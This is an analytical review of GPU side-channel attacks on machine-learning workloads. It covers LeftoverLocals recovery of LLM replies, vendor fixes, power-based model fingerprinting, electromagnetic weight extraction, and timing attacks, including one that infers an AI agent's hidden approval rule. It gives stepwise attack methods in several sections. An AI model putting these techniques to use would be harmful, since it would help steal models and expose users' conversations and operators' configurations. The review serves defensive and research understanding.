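The attacker already has the real matrix from the first stage, and the input list is small. A fast kernel usually loads the whole list into local memory because every score depends on every number in it, so each compute unit working on the output layer probably holds a complete copy. That would explain why Sorensen and Khlaaf could capture the list with a listener using only a few threads and little memory.

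The published sizes are about 128 MB for the matrix and 4 KB for the input. Both figures are almost certainly counts of values, not bytes. Conference slides by Sorensen and Khlaaf describe a matrix of 32,001 by 4,096 values and an input of 4,096 values. The matrix therefore has about 131 million values, which is 128 thousand times 1,024. The published sizes would be correct in bytes only if each value took up one byte, but floating-point values typically take up 2 or 4. At 4 bytes each, the input is 16 KB and the matrix about 524 MB.

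The mix-up doesn't affect the demonstration, because 16 kilobytes fit easily into the 64 kilobytes of one compute unit, but it matters for other hardware and models. On a GPU with only 16 kilobytes of local memory per unit, the input would fill the memory. A model with an input four times as long would need all 64 kilobytes on the AMD card. The kernel would have to load any longer input in parts, and the listener might find only the last part.

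The listener also picks up data from the victim's other kernels, so the attacker has to pick out the output layer's input. Sorensen and Khlaaf searched for a block of floating-point values of the right length with zeros on both sides. In their tests, such a block came from the output layer nearly every time. They expect an attacker would have to adjust the pattern for a different model or GPU.

The demonstration recovered the model's replies but not the user's questions, although a reply often gives the question away. Press reports described it more broadly. TechRepublic's *Attackers Could Eavesdrop on AI Conversations on GPUs* said that the attacker can see the conversation. 9to5Mac's *Apple GPU security flaw confirmed in iPhone 12 and M2 MacBook Air* gave the results of ChatGPT queries as an example of what an attacker could view on Apple's chips. That example is misleading because OpenAI's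 servers, not the phone's GPU, compute ChatGPT's replies. The second stage of the attack also requires the model's weights, which OpenAI keeps secret. On a phone or laptop, this attack threatens models that run on the device.

### Missing words and a modified victim

The listener has to run after the output layer's kernel and before the victim's next kernel overwrites local memory. The attacker can't control the GPU's scheduler and can only launch the listener repeatedly. If the scheduler runs the listener twice before the model computes another token, the attacker gets the same token twice. If one of the victim's other kernels runs first, the attacker misses that token. Sometimes the listener mistakes other data for the output layer's input, and the attacker gets an unrelated word.

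In other errors, the wrong word was close in meaning to the right one. In the published example, the attacker's version wrongly included "Facebook" in a text that mentioned companies such as Google and Amazon. Sorensen and Khlaaf attribute such errors to the listener sometimes capturing a slightly corrupted input, which then decodes to a similar token. Random choice could also cause them, because chat software often picks at random among the highest-scoring tokens. An attacker who recomputes the scores learns which token ranked first, but not which one the software picked.

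Sorensen and Khlaaf say that the attack reproduces replies "with high fidelity". They support this with an example session, which shows that an attacker can follow a reply, but they give no error rate, so readers can't tell how many words an attacker would typically miss.

Sorensen and Khlaaf also changed the victim's software. The original llama.cpp routine for multiplying a matrix by a list stored partial sums in local memory, not the list itself, and added them up at the end. They replaced it with their own routine, which keeps the list in local memory, and they describe this as the better programming practice.

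Sorensen and Khlaaf mention that a more complex method, based on linear algebra, would work against the original routine. The attacker would presumably treat each partial sum as an equation with known weights and solve for the 4,096 numbers of the input, which takes at least 4,096 independent equations. Capturing that many sums for every token would be much harder than copying one list, and they did not demonstrate it. Their experiment is good evidence that a common way of writing this kernel exposes replies, but it does not establish that an unmodified llama.cpp did so.

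The leak itself doesn't depend on this change. Sorensen and Khlaaf observed it between programs on multi-user Linux servers and on Windows and Mac desktops, including between containers. They thought large cloud providers were unlikely to share GPUs in this way.

On phones, the attack worked only when the listener and the victim's app were on the screen side by side, or when someone switched quickly from the victim's app to the listener. The researchers could not run a listener in the background while another app used the GPU in the foreground. This makes secret, continuous listening much less practical on a phone than on a shared server.

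### Clearing local memory without leaving a gap

Clearing local memory stops the leak only if the clearing happens before any other program can run. The Mesa graphics drivers, which are open source, already cleared local memory on AMD GPUs after each compute kernel. AMD's RX 7900 XT leaked with these drivers anyway, because the clearing was a separate kernel that had to wait in the queue:

1. The victim's kernel finishes and leaves its data in local memory.
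2. The GPU starts the next kernel in the queue, which happens to be the attacker's listener. It copies the data.
3. The GPU starts the clearing kernel, which overwrites data that the attacker already has.

Sorensen and Khlaaf conclude that the calculation and the clearing must be *atomic*, which means that no other kernel can run between them.

Programmers can prevent this leak themselves by making every kernel write zeros to its local memory before it ends. If the GPU switches programs only between kernels, the next program finds only zeros. If the GPU can interrupt a kernel partway through, as NVIDIA's can, another program may read the memory before the kernel clears it, unless the driver or the hardware also protects local memory during the interruption.

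The compiler can undo this work by removing the instructions that write the zeros. Compilers speed up programs by removing instructions that don't affect the result, and a kernel never reads zeros written at its very end. A programmer can mark the memory as *volatile*, which tells the compiler to keep every read and write. Checking that the compiler has kept the writes is difficult, since systems typically don't store the finished GPU code as a file and few tools can analyse it. Many users also run kernels they did not write. In the demonstration, the matrix multiplications came from a library called CLBlast, so a llama.cpp user would have had to find and change the relevant code there.

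WebGPU, an interface that lets web pages use the GPU, sets local memory to zero before a kernel can read it and checks that the kernel stays within the memory it has reserved. Sorensen and Khlaaf wrote a listener for WebGPU and got only zeros, even on GPUs that leaked through other interfaces. They say the checks slow programs significantly but give no figure of their own, and they warn that a bug in a GPU compiler might let an attacker get around the checks.

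WebGPU clears the memory before a kernel uses it, which protects other programs from a malicious web page. This probably doesn't protect a model that runs inside a web page, because WebGPU doesn't clear the memory afterwards, so a listener outside the browser could still read what the model left behind. Sorensen and Khlaaf therefore want memory cleared at a lower level, such as the driver, where it would cover every program on the machine.

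### AMD's optional operating mode

AMD put its remedy in the driver. Its bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks* (SB-6010) describes the same kind of operating mode that AMD offers against leftover register data.

The bulletin mentions only clearing registers, but the Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation* shows that the mode also clears local memory. The driver gives one process at a time access to the part of the GPU that runs graphics and compute kernels. When the GPU switches to another process, a small program called the *cleaner shader* clears local memory and registers. According to Phoronix's *AMD Implementing Process Isolation Support For Their GPU/Accelerator Driver*, the firmware of the GPU's command processor uses this program between processes, so the clearing does not have to queue with the attacker's kernels. An administrator can also start the cleaner shader by hand,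 for example when a user logs out, and the GPU then accepts no new tasks until it finishes.

Running one process at a time also prevents an attacker from reading a kernel's data while the kernel is still working. CERT/CC, which coordinated the disclosure, warns of this danger.

AMD expects the mode to slow down systems that would otherwise run several programs at once, mostly through the lost parallelism rather than the clearing itself. It gives no measurements. If four programs each need a quarter of the GPU and together finish in one second, running them one at a time takes four seconds, provided none can use more than its quarter. The slowdown is therefore largest on GPUs that several tenants would use at once, where the protection is most needed. An operator who gives the whole GPU to one program loses almost nothing, but also has no other tenant to worry about.

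That may be why AMD leaves the mode off by default. Installing the new driver adds no protection until an administrator switches the mode on. In May 2025, Srinivasan Shanmugam of AMD added an option to the Linux kernel that enforces isolation without running the cleaner shader. Programs then take turns on the GPU but can still find each other's leftovers in local memory, which is what LeftoverLocals exploits. An administrator who wants protection therefore has to make sure that clearing is on too.

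When Sorensen presented the flaw at a conference in 2024, AMD was aiming for a patch by the end of April. The rollout began in May 2024 and continued through 2025. AMD distinguishes between protecting virtual machines from each other and protecting programs within one system:

| AMD product | Driver that offers the mode | Date in the bulletin |
|---|---|---|
| Instinct MI300X, between virtual machines | Updated host driver | May 2024 |
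| Instinct MI300A and MI300X, within one system | ROCm 6.2.4 | None |
| Instinct MI210 and MI250, within one system | ROCm 6.3.1 | None |
| Instinct MI210, between virtual machines | Host driver 7.0.5 and new firmware | 9 June 2025 |
| Radeon RX 5000 and 6000, Linux | Radeon Software for Linux 25.10.1 | 21 May 2025 |
| Radeon RX 7000 and 9000, Windows | Adrenalin Edition 25.6.1 | 5 June 2025 |
| Radeon RX 5000, 6000 and Vega, Windows | Later Adrenalin Edition drivers | Planned for October 2025 |

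The planned dates come from the bulletin's 18 July 2025 revision. AMD asks owners of several other data-centre products, including the MI100 and the Radeon PRO V620, to contact the company, and refers Linux users with Vega cards to their distribution's provider.

Data-centre accelerators got the mode first. The initial Linux code also supported only Instinct chips, and Phoronix's *AMD "Cleaner Shader" Coming For GFX11.0.3 GPUs To Help Ensure User/App Isolation* reported a later extension to graphics built into processors, such as the Radeon 780M. Owners of the RX 7900 XT, the RX 7000-series card used in the demonstration, got a Windows driver with the mode almost 17 months after the public disclosure and nearly 21 months after AMD had acknowledged the report.

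### Patches from the other manufacturers

Trail of Bits had reported the flaw to CERT/CC on 8 September 2023 and gave the manufacturers 125 days to respond instead of the usual 90. It also informed the Khronos Group, which maintains the OpenCL and Vulkan programming standards. Sorensen and Khlaaf argue that several tested platforms clearly violated the Vulkan standard, which requires drivers to respect whatever the operating system guarantees about one process seeing another's memory.

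Imagination had the most complete fix by the time of the disclosure. It changed its drivers and firmware to prevent the leak and gave the new version, 23.3, to its customers in December 2023. Those customers are device makers, so a phone's owner is protected only after the maker passes the update on.

SC Media reported that Qualcomm's first fix, a firmware update on 11 January 2024, covered only the Adreno 630 family of GPUs, found in devices with the Snapdragon 845 chip. Neither of the two Qualcomm phones that had leaked data in the tests used that chip. One had a Snapdragon 835, which Trail of Bits said might still be vulnerable. Qualcomm told SC Media it was working on more patches. Google included protections for AMD and Qualcomm GPUs in the ChromeOS versions it released on the day of the disclosure.

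Apple did not respond until three days before publication. It then confirmed that its A17 and M3 processors contained fixes but, according to SC Media, gave no details about older devices. Sorensen and Khlaaf had retested some of those older devices on 10 January 2024 and found that the A12 iPad Air no longer leaked but the M2 MacBook Air still did. Apple acknowledged to the press that the M2 MacBook Air and the iPhone 12 were affected. Sorensen's conference slides later that year still listed the M2 as unpatched.

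## Inferring a model's design from performance counters and power readings

Clearing memory removes leftover data but does not hide how hard a GPU is working. Operators and programmers need that information, so manufacturers build measuring tools into the chip. *Performance counters* count events such as memory reads and cache misses, which helps programmers find out why a kernel is slow. Sensors report power use and temperature. A neural network runs the same layers in the same order for every input, so these readings form a regular pattern from which an attacker can infer the model's design.

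Different types of layer use the hardware differently. Suppose a network stores each weight in 2 bytes. A fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, so the GPU reads about 34 megabytes from global memory and uses each weight once. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image. With 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels and 64 input channels, it has only 36,864 weights, or 74 kilobytes, but it uses each one 3,136 times on a 56 by 56 pixel image. It does about seven times as many multiplications as the fully connected layer with less than 1/400 as many weights. A counter of memory reads would clearly distinguish the two. It would also hint at their size, since a fully connected layer with half as many outputs has half as many weights.

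### Reading the counters of one's own program

*Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2018) gave the first practical demonstration on GPUs. Its spy program used two kinds of reading, one of which was the amount of GPU memory in use. Standard interfaces reported this amount to any program. A web browser reserves GPU memory in steps that depend on the page it is drawing, so a series of these readings identified the website.

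The other kind was performance counters. The spy ran on the same GPU as a neural network and recorded the counters for its own kernels, whose memory use changed with the victim's activity. It used these readings to estimate how many neurons a layer had. The paper calls this deriving the network's "internal parameters". "Parameters" usually means weights, but here it means the neuron count, and the spy recovered no weights.

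NVIDIA responded in 2019 by changing its drivers so that, by default, only administrators can read the counters. Programs can still check how much GPU memory is free, because they need this figure before they reserve more.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues went further in *Leaky DNN* (2020), which recovered the sequence of a network's layers while the victim was training it. The attack relies on time slicing and works much like Prime+Probe:

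1. The spy runs a short kernel that reads a fixed set of its own data, which the GPU keeps in its caches.
2. The GPU switches to the victim, whose layers push out some of the spy's data.
3. The GPU switches back, and the spy has to fetch the missing data again. This extra work is the *context-switching penalty*, and the counters for the spy's own kernel record it.
4. The spy repeats this for as long as the victim trains. A classifier then turns the series of penalties into a series of layers.

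The classifier was a recurrent neural network, which uses earlier readings when it labels the current one. This helps because layers tend to appear in typical orders. Other classifiers estimated the *hyperparameters*, settings a designer chooses before training, such as the dimensions of each layer.

Mohammadi and colleagues describe Leaky DNN as an attack that exploits delays during context switches, while Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (*Energon*, 2025) say that it used performance counters. These descriptions are compatible because context switches cause the delays and the counters measure them.

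Kim and colleagues, whose timing attack needs no counters, matched each victim to one of 20 known networks. Leaky DNN assembled a design layer by layer, so it could in principle describe a network the attacker had never profiled, as long as the layer types were familiar. Training also made the task easier because it repeats the same sequence thousands of times, which lets an attacker correct a mistake in one pass by comparing that pass with others.

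The length of a time slice limits how much detail the attacker can recover. If a slice lasts about 2 milliseconds and each of the victim's layers takes half a millisecond, one penalty combines the effects of four layers. NVIDIA had already restricted the counters when the attack appeared, so an attacker on a current system would need administrator rights or an outdated driver.

### Power and temperature readings from transformers

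NVIDIA's restriction did not cover power and temperature readings. Chaudhuri and colleagues read both with nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command-line monitoring tool, which any user can run. Because the physical sensors measure the whole chip, a tenant with only part of a GPU may see a neighbour's work affect the readings.

Chaudhuri and colleagues targeted *transformers*, the type of network behind today's language models. They first ran a small translation model on a laptop GPU. Power use rose to about 6 watts while the model's encoder processed the input text. It then climbed in steps to about 20 watts while the decoder generated the translation one word at a time, because each new word lengthened the text the decoder had to process. An image-recognition network on the same GPU drew a steady 27.5 watts.

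The main tests used an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre card. Each model ran continuously for 120 seconds while the monitoring program took seven readings a second, about 840 in all. The readings were 143 milliseconds apart, too far apart to measure individual layers, which usually take a few milliseconds at most in models of this size. The classifier probably relied on the overall power level and how fast the chip heated up.

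Chaudhuri and colleagues recorded 100 runs of each model and used 80 percent of them to train the classifier. The candidates were eight public language models and eight public vision models, with four families in each group. Some families were larger than others, so an attacker who always guessed the largest would be right more than a quarter of the time.

| What the classifier had to name | Average accuracy | Accuracy of always naming the most common answer |
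|---|---|---|
| Family of a language model | 89% | 50% |
| Family of a vision model | 84.75% | 37.5% |
| Number of attention heads, among four T5 models | 100% | 25% |
| Number of layers, among two Meta models | 100% | 50% |

*Attention heads* are parallel parts of a layer that relate the tokens of a text to one another. The perfect score for counting them is weaker evidence than it appears, because the four T5 models, which have 8, 12, 16 and 32 heads, also differ greatly in overall size. A classifier that had learned only which model draws more power would give the right number of heads every time.

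A test with nine custom-built models is somewhat better evidence, because models with 12 layers could have 8, 12 or 16 heads. The classifier again identified the number of heads correctly in every run, and among the models with 16 heads it identified the number of layers correctly in 96.25 percent of runs. However, the classifier had trained on all nine designs. Chaudhuri and colleagues say they trained their classifiers to detect known architectures, so this is closed-set identification.

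The attack was somewhat robust to noise. When another program multiplied matrices on the same GPU, the classifier still identified the correct language model family 89.25 percent of the time on average. Accuracy fell from 100 to 92 percent on the Meta models and from 100 to 87 percent on T5.

Other conditions were more favourable than a cloud tenant could expect. The researchers let the GPU cool to 28 °C before each run, but a busy data-centre card rarely gets that cold. They argue that an attacker could skip the cooling because a real service runs the same model continuously. However, a real service's load varies with traffic, and the same model would draw different amounts of power as batch sizes changed.

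It is also unclear whether the attack works across hardware partitions. Chaudhuri and colleagues assume that attacker and victim use separate MIG instances, but the A40 they used does not support MIG. They argue plausibly that the sensors measure the whole chip, but they did not test this on partitioned hardware.

They then tried to show that the leaked details are useful. Knowing that a translation model had six layers in its encoder and decoder and eight attention heads, they built a substitute whose translations scored 93.5 out of 100 for similarity in meaning. The score hardly changed when they varied the size of one of the substitute's internal components. It was 93.5 at a size of 512, 93.08 at 1,024 and 93.53 at 2,048. If getting this size wrong makes so little difference, it is hard to tell how much the two leaked numbers contributed. The training data may have mattered far more.

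In another test, they used substitutes for two vision models to create manipulated images, which fooled the originals in 83 to 99 percent of cases. They give no success rate for substitutes with the wrong design, so this test also doesn't show whether having the right design matters.

### Weights from electromagnetic emissions

Attackers who can place measuring equipment near the chip can learn more. *BarraCUDA* recovered weights this way from a GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to tensor cores, the specialised circuits that do most of the matrix multiplication in current models.

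Their main target was a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for devices such as robots and cameras. They took an infrared image of the chip to locate its multiprocessors, then held a probe directly above them. The method, *correlation power analysis*, tests guesses about one weight at a time:

1. The attacker feeds the network a known input and records the emissions.
2. For each possible value of the weight, the attacker calculates how many bits in a register would flip when the GPU stores the result. With an input of 3 and a register that starts at zero, a weight of 1 gives 3, or 11 in binary, and flips two bits. A weight of 5 gives 15, or 1111, and flips four.
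3. The attacker repeats this with many inputs. Flipping more bits takes more energy, so the predictions for the correct weight should rise and fall with the measured signal, while those for wrong weights should not.

Many threads run at once on a GPU, so their signals mix. Horvath and colleagues exploited the fact that threads in the same group multiply the same weight by different inputs. They added up the predicted bit flips across the group and compared the total with the mixed signal. This recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image-recognition network. The paper gives the average number of recordings needed as both 300,000 and 100,000, but either figure is well below the millions that BarraCUDA required. By combining signals from three moments in the same recording, they identified one weight with about 10,000 recordings.

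The attacker had to control the inputs. Each stored result depended on four weights, and Horvath and colleagues isolated one weight by setting three of the four inputs to zero. This works for the first layer of an image network, whose inputs are pixels, but not for a language model, which first converts each token into a fixed list of numbers that the user cannot change.

These were *near-field* measurements, taken right next to the chip. Horvath and colleagues also measured the *far field*, where the emissions spread out as radio waves. For their second target, an NVIDIA RTX 4090 desktop card, they calculate that this region begins about 1 centimetre from the chip, but caution that other parts of the card may radiate too. They placed an antenna 25 centimetres away, then 100 centimetres away with a pane of glass in between, while the card ran Llama 3.2 1B, an open language model with about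 a billion weights.

The number of generated tokens was clearly visible in the signal, and larger batches of requests showed up as longer processing times. Extracting weights was much harder. Horvath and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights in a calculation and had to find the eighth among 5,106 candidates. They tried this for one weight in each of three matrices, using 2 million recordings made through the glass. The correct value ranked first in one matrix, and fifth and twelfth in the other two.

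Without the seven known weights, the attacker would have to consider roughly 20 trillion combinations for each unknown weight and would also need a way to hold part of the calculation constant. Horvath and colleagues say exploiting the far-field leak is "not yet practical".

They suggest that attackers could focus on models adapted with LoRA, which trains a small number of additional weights and leaves the original public model unchanged. Attackers would then have fewer weights to steal, but the experiment targeted Llama's ordinary weights, not LoRA weights.

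A cloud tenant cannot carry out either attack, and usually doesn't know which building the server is in. Someone who buys a robot to steal the private model inside it has the access that the near-field attack requires, as do some data-centre employees. But an employee would still have to separate one GPU's signal from those of its neighbours.

### The gap between a design and billions of weights

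In April 2026, Adnan Siraj Rakin of Binghamton University wrote on the blog Computer Architecture Today that side channels have revealed model architectures, but that none can "scalably and predictably recover" the weights of models with billions of parameters. This is one researcher's opinion rather than a systematic survey, but Rakin works on recovering weights himself and has little reason to play down the threat.

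In their survey, Mohammadi and colleagues describe some of the obstacles. An encryption key is short and has a fixed length, while a network may have billions of weights. How much those weights leak can vary from layer to layer, and compilers, scheduling and changing input sizes add noise.

Rakin thinks attackers should aim for a model that behaves like the original on the inputs they care about, which does not require the exact weights. Side channels could supply rough information, such as how many weights are zero or how many bits each weight uses, and the attacker would train a copy to fill in the rest. But he concedes that this usually requires some of the victim's training data, which a tenant on the same GPU is unlikely to have.

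### Restricting the readings

*Rendered Insecure* proposed limiting how often programs can request readings, or making the readings less precise. Both would work well against attacks that depend on brief changes, such as Leaky DNN. They would do less against Energon, which succeeded with seven readings a second. If one model draws 150 watts for minutes and another draws 200, the two are still easy to tell apart when readings are rounded to the nearest 10 watts.

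Chaudhuri and colleagues propose letting only administrators read the power and temperature sensors, and showing other users only utilization and memory use. That closes the channel they used but leaves open the one that *Rendered Insecure* used to identify websites. The host has to enforce the restriction, because cloud customers are often administrators of their own virtual machines. Chaudhuri and colleagues also suggest hiding the architecture by preparing several variants of a model that do the same job and picking one at random for each request. For electromagnetic leaks, Horvath and colleagues recommend metal shielding to guard against distant antennas, and randomising the calculations or their order to guard against probes.

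When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their attack, NVIDIA replied that operators should disable these readings in security-sensitive settings, including confidential computing and MIG. This leaves the decision to operators, some of whom have publicly exposed far more data than a neighbour's power use.

In October 2026, the security company Lava reported that more than 2,000 servers were publishing their GPU readings on the open internet. The servers required no password and ran DCGM Exporter, a tool that makes GPU measurements available at a web address for monitoring software to collect (NVIDIA, *DCGM Exporter*). Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that Lava's four scans between March and May found more than 12,000 GPUs belonging to nearly 300 organisations.

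Anyone who found such a server could see each GPU's exact model, unique ID, load, memory use, power, temperature and errors. Some organisations would want to keep even this secret. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Lava later used the same data to identify 32 NVIDIA B300 chips, which US rules bar from export to China, on China Telecom's network. Lava cautioned that an internet address does not prove where the hardware is, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026).

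About a quarter of the servers also exposed debugging functions that an attacker could overload until the exporter crashed. This flaw, CVE-2026-47483, has a severity score of 8.2 out of 10. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) rates the effect on availability as high and the effect on confidentiality as low, so the score mostly reflects the danger of a crash. Help Net Security advises upgrading to version 4.8.2 or later, but AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists versions through 4.8.2 as affected, so a version after 4.8.2 is the safer choice. Upgrading does not hide the readings, so the operator also has to put the exporter on a private network or behind a firewall.

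The readings included the kinds of power and temperature data that Energon used, but no weights, prompts or replies, and Lava did not report identifying any model. An outsider could collect these readings without renting a share of the GPU. But an exporter that updates every 30 seconds would provide only four readings in the two minutes in which Chaudhuri and colleagues collected 840. That might be enough to distinguish a large model from a small one under steady load, but probably not to count a model's layers.

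## Identifying a running model from timing on the same GPU

An operator who hides performance counters and power readings cannot easily stop tenants from timing their own programs. Kim and colleagues, who presented TIMESLICE-SANDWICH at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026, used only such timing to identify which of 20 neural networks another program was training. They measured how long the GPU's scheduler let the other program run, whereas Leaky DNN used counters to measure the victim's effect on the caches.

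### How a nearly idle program times its neighbour

When a program starts kernels or copies data, NVIDIA's driver collects the work into a *time-slice group* and puts the group on a list. The GPU's hardware scheduler cycles through this list, activating one group at a time and letting it use the GPU for a time slice.

An upper limit on each time slice keeps a program with long kernels from making all the others wait. The limit was about 2 milliseconds on all three cards that Kim and colleagues tested. A kernel that needs longer resumes on the program's next turn.

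A slice can also end early. *Berth* (2026), which measured scheduling on a data-centre GPU, found that the scheduler switches as soon as the running program has nothing left to do, so a program with half a millisecond of work holds the GPU for only half a millisecond. The leak arises because the length of a slice depends on what the program was doing.

The attacker's kernel is a single thread that counts through an empty loop. It uses almost no memory or arithmetic, so competition for the hardware barely affects it. The loop runs for slightly longer than one slice, which forces the scheduler to interrupt it once and let the neighbour run. The GPU's own cycle counter may stop during another program's slice, so Kim and colleagues used a CUDA timing function that includes the interruption. Any program can call it. The result has three parts:

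measured time = the loop's own running time + the neighbour's slice + about 0.2 milliseconds

Kim and colleagues describe the last part as measurement overhead. It is probably mostly the time taken to switch programs, which *Berth* also puts at about 0.2 milliseconds.

Suppose the loop takes 3.0 milliseconds when it runs alone, and the attacker times it four times beside a victim. The numbers in this example are invented:

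| Measured time | Victim's slice (measured time minus 3.2 ms) |
|---|---|
| 3.8 ms | 0.6 ms |
| 5.0 ms | 1.8 ms |
| 5.2 ms | 2.0 ms |
| 3.5 ms | 0.3 ms |

The 2.0-millisecond slice reached the limit, so the victim's kernel may have continued in a later slice. If the same four values keep recurring, the victim is probably repeating the same work, as a network does in training. A deeper network usually takes more slices before its pattern repeats.

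Long kernels make the pattern less clear. Kernels of 2.5 and 3.5 milliseconds both start with a full slice and differ only in the remainder. Each run of the loop captures one slice, which may be the full one or the remainder. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the measurements became noisier once the neighbour's kernels exceeded 2 milliseconds.

### Twenty networks on three graphics cards

The victims were image-recognition networks being trained with PyTorch, a widely used software library. Eight belonged to the VGG family, eight to ResNet and four to ShuffleNet. Many were very similar, such as VGG-11 and VGG-13, which differ by two layers.

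Kim and colleagues recorded 100 *epochs*, or passes through the training images, for each network. Each epoch used 4,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. The paper reports 20,000 recordings in total, but 100 epochs of 20 networks make only 2,000. The team trained a classifier on these recordings that processes the measurements in order. They tested it on 50 new epochs of each network with the same photographs, and on 50 more with ImageNet photographs that the attacker had not used.

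| Graphics card | NVIDIA generation | F1 score, same images | F1 score, different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | Turing | 94.90% | 94.04% |
| RTX 3080 | Ampere | 93.73% | 93.53% |
| RTX 4090 | Ada Lovelace | 95.75% | 94.43% |

The overall average was 94.40 percent, and the attacker had to observe only one epoch. Changing the images made little difference, as expected, since how long a kernel runs depends on the sizes of the layers and images, not on what the images show.

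All three cards are desktop models. Kim and colleagues tested only NVIDIA GPUs, but they expect the method to work on AMD and Intel GPUs too, because those also use time slices.

### Background programs, MPS and web pages

On the RTX 4090, Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment while one, two or three copies of a benchmark program ran in the background. They varied the number of copies separately for the attacker's advance recordings and for the attack itself. The F1 score averaged 85.87 percent when the two numbers matched and 67.67 percent when they differed. The lowest score, 50.16 percent, came from recordings made with one copy running and an attack made with three.

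The paper's headline figure for noisy conditions, 73.74 percent, is the average of three matching and six differing combinations. A different mix would have raised or lowered it, so it doesn't predict how well the attack would work on a typical shared server. Kim and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use NVIDIA's monitoring tool to count the active programs and adapt the attack to that number, but they did not test this.

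The background programs also probably added little to most measurements. Kim and colleagues discarded measurements about half a millisecond or more above the value for a full victim slice, and these made up only 0.08 percent of the total. A second tenant training its own network could add up to 2 milliseconds, as much as the victim itself.

MPS removed the signal between two CUDA programs because it runs them at the same time, so the scheduler doesn't interrupt the attacker's loop to run the victim. But graphics programs can't use MPS, so they still take turns with the programs that do. The attack on Chrome therefore worked about as well with MPS as without it, picking the right website out of 200 in 93.56 and 92.11 percent of cases, respectively. Kim and colleagues did not repeat their neural network experiment with MPS enabled. Turning on MPS to stop this attack also lets tenants compete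 directly for caches and memory, which creates other side channels.

The attacker has to run a program on the victim's machine, since a web page is not enough. A browser's compiler would probably remove a loop that does nothing. Web pages also lack a suitable timer, because a counter that runs on the GPU stops during other programs' slices, and WebGPU's optional timestamps may not line up with the scheduler's switches. Kim and colleagues conclude that the attack cannot work from JavaScript in practice, but they leave open whether a new method could get around these obstacles.

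### Fine-tuned and unlisted models

*Fine-tuning* a public network (training it further on private data) usually doesn't change its layer sizes or how long its kernels run. The attacker would therefore probably still recognise the public original, without learning anything about the new weights.

Even recognising the original model could be harder than in the experiment. A different batch size or number format would change how long the kernels run, and the reported tests varied neither. An attacker might have to profile every candidate model under several settings.

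Closed-set identification cannot name a network that is not on its list. Motta also acknowledges this limitation for his own classifier in *TEXAS*, a 2026 master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano. He used two measuring programs on three NVIDIA desktop cards. One fetched data through the texture units, circuits originally designed for images. The other used a dedicated hardware path to copy data from global memory to the on-chip memory that NVIDIA calls shared memory. How much each program slowed down depended on what the victim was running.

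The 30 workloads were 25 neural networks and five cryptocurrency-mining programs. Motta's classifier identified the general category, such as transformer or image-recognition network, with F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.94. Individual models were harder to tell apart. On one card, the F1 score was 0.96 for distinguishing two types of recurrent network but only 0.63 for distinguishing two image generators, where guessing would give about 0.5.

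In another test, Motta estimated the number of convolutional layers in DenseNet-121, which he had left out of the training data. The true number was 120, and the average estimates ranged from about 80 to 107, depending on the images and on whether the network was training or running. Timing gave a rough idea of the network's size, but far too little information to rebuild it. The estimator had been trained on two larger networks of the same family, so an unfamiliar design would probably be even harder to estimate.

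Motta attributes the slowdowns to contention between programs running concurrently, but he ran them without MPS, so they may often have taken turns. Some of the slow readings could come from caches that the victim had filled during its turn. His results are good evidence that a neighbour's effect on memory access identifies workloads, but weaker evidence that the two programs must use the hardware at the same time.

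### From training to answering requests

A model answering requests runs only the forward part of the calculation, at irregular times and with batches that change with traffic, so it lacks the steady repetition of training. Motta's layer estimates were generally worse for a network answering requests than for one in training.

Small requests also leave gaps between kernels. In *Berth*, an image-recognition network with a batch of eight images kept the GPU busy for only 68 percent of the 5.3 milliseconds it needed. Another program can take over in these gaps and hold the GPU for up to a full slice, so the attacker's loop would delay the victim and change the pattern it was supposed to measure. The 94.40 percent that Kim and colleagues achieved during training therefore may not apply to a model in service.

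Timing can still reveal something about a language model answering requests. In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) adapted the timing program from TIMESLICE-SANDWICH to find out which instruction an AI agent had received. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to delete files or send messages. Its operator gives it standing instructions in a *system prompt*, which outsiders normally cannot see.

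The attacker already knew the model and the two possible approval rules. One rule required the agent to ask the user before a consequential action, and the other required it to act first. Fu and colleagues call the choice between them the *policy state*. A successful attack therefore reveals only which rule is in use, which is one bit, and not the text of an unknown prompt.

The victim was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open *mixture-of-experts* model. Each of its expert layers contains many small networks, called experts, and selects a few of them for each token. The software ran every selected expert as separate work, so processing time depended on the selection. The rule influenced that selection even though the model had processed it before the measurements began:

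1. The model processes the system prompt and stores its keys and values in the KV cache.
2. A task arrives. Its text is the same under both rules.
3. The model uses the stored keys and values when it processes the task, so the rule affects the activations and, through them, the choice of experts.
4. The attacker measures how long the GPU is busy with the task and compares the result with earlier recordings for each rule.

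In one test, requests under the cautious rule were 82.6 milliseconds faster on average. Both rules had the same number of tokens, so prompt length could not explain the difference. Most other language models use all their weights for every token, so a different instruction of the same length would probably change their timing much less.

### How well the attack on the agent worked

Fu and colleagues ran the attacker and victim on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU, where they shared either the whole card or a single MIG instance. The largest test had 120 scenarios covering six kinds of action, including deleting data and changing permissions. Each scenario had five versions, which differed in whether and how the user had authorised the action.

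For actions that the user had not approved, the attack identified the rule with 94.17 percent *balanced accuracy*, the average of the success rates for the two rules. Guessing would give 50 percent. Over all five versions, 1,093 of 1,200 answers were correct. Even when both rules led the agent to the same decision, the attack could identify the rule from timing with 88.82 percent balanced accuracy. Fu and colleagues fixed their method of analysis before collecting the data, so they are unlikely to have tuned it to get a good result.

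The test conditions favored the attacker, however. It had profiled the model with both rules on exactly the same tasks, knew the order of the requests, and could average two requests for each answer. The victim handled one request at a time, and no third program used the same GPU or instance. A public service that processes many unknown requests together would meet few of these conditions.

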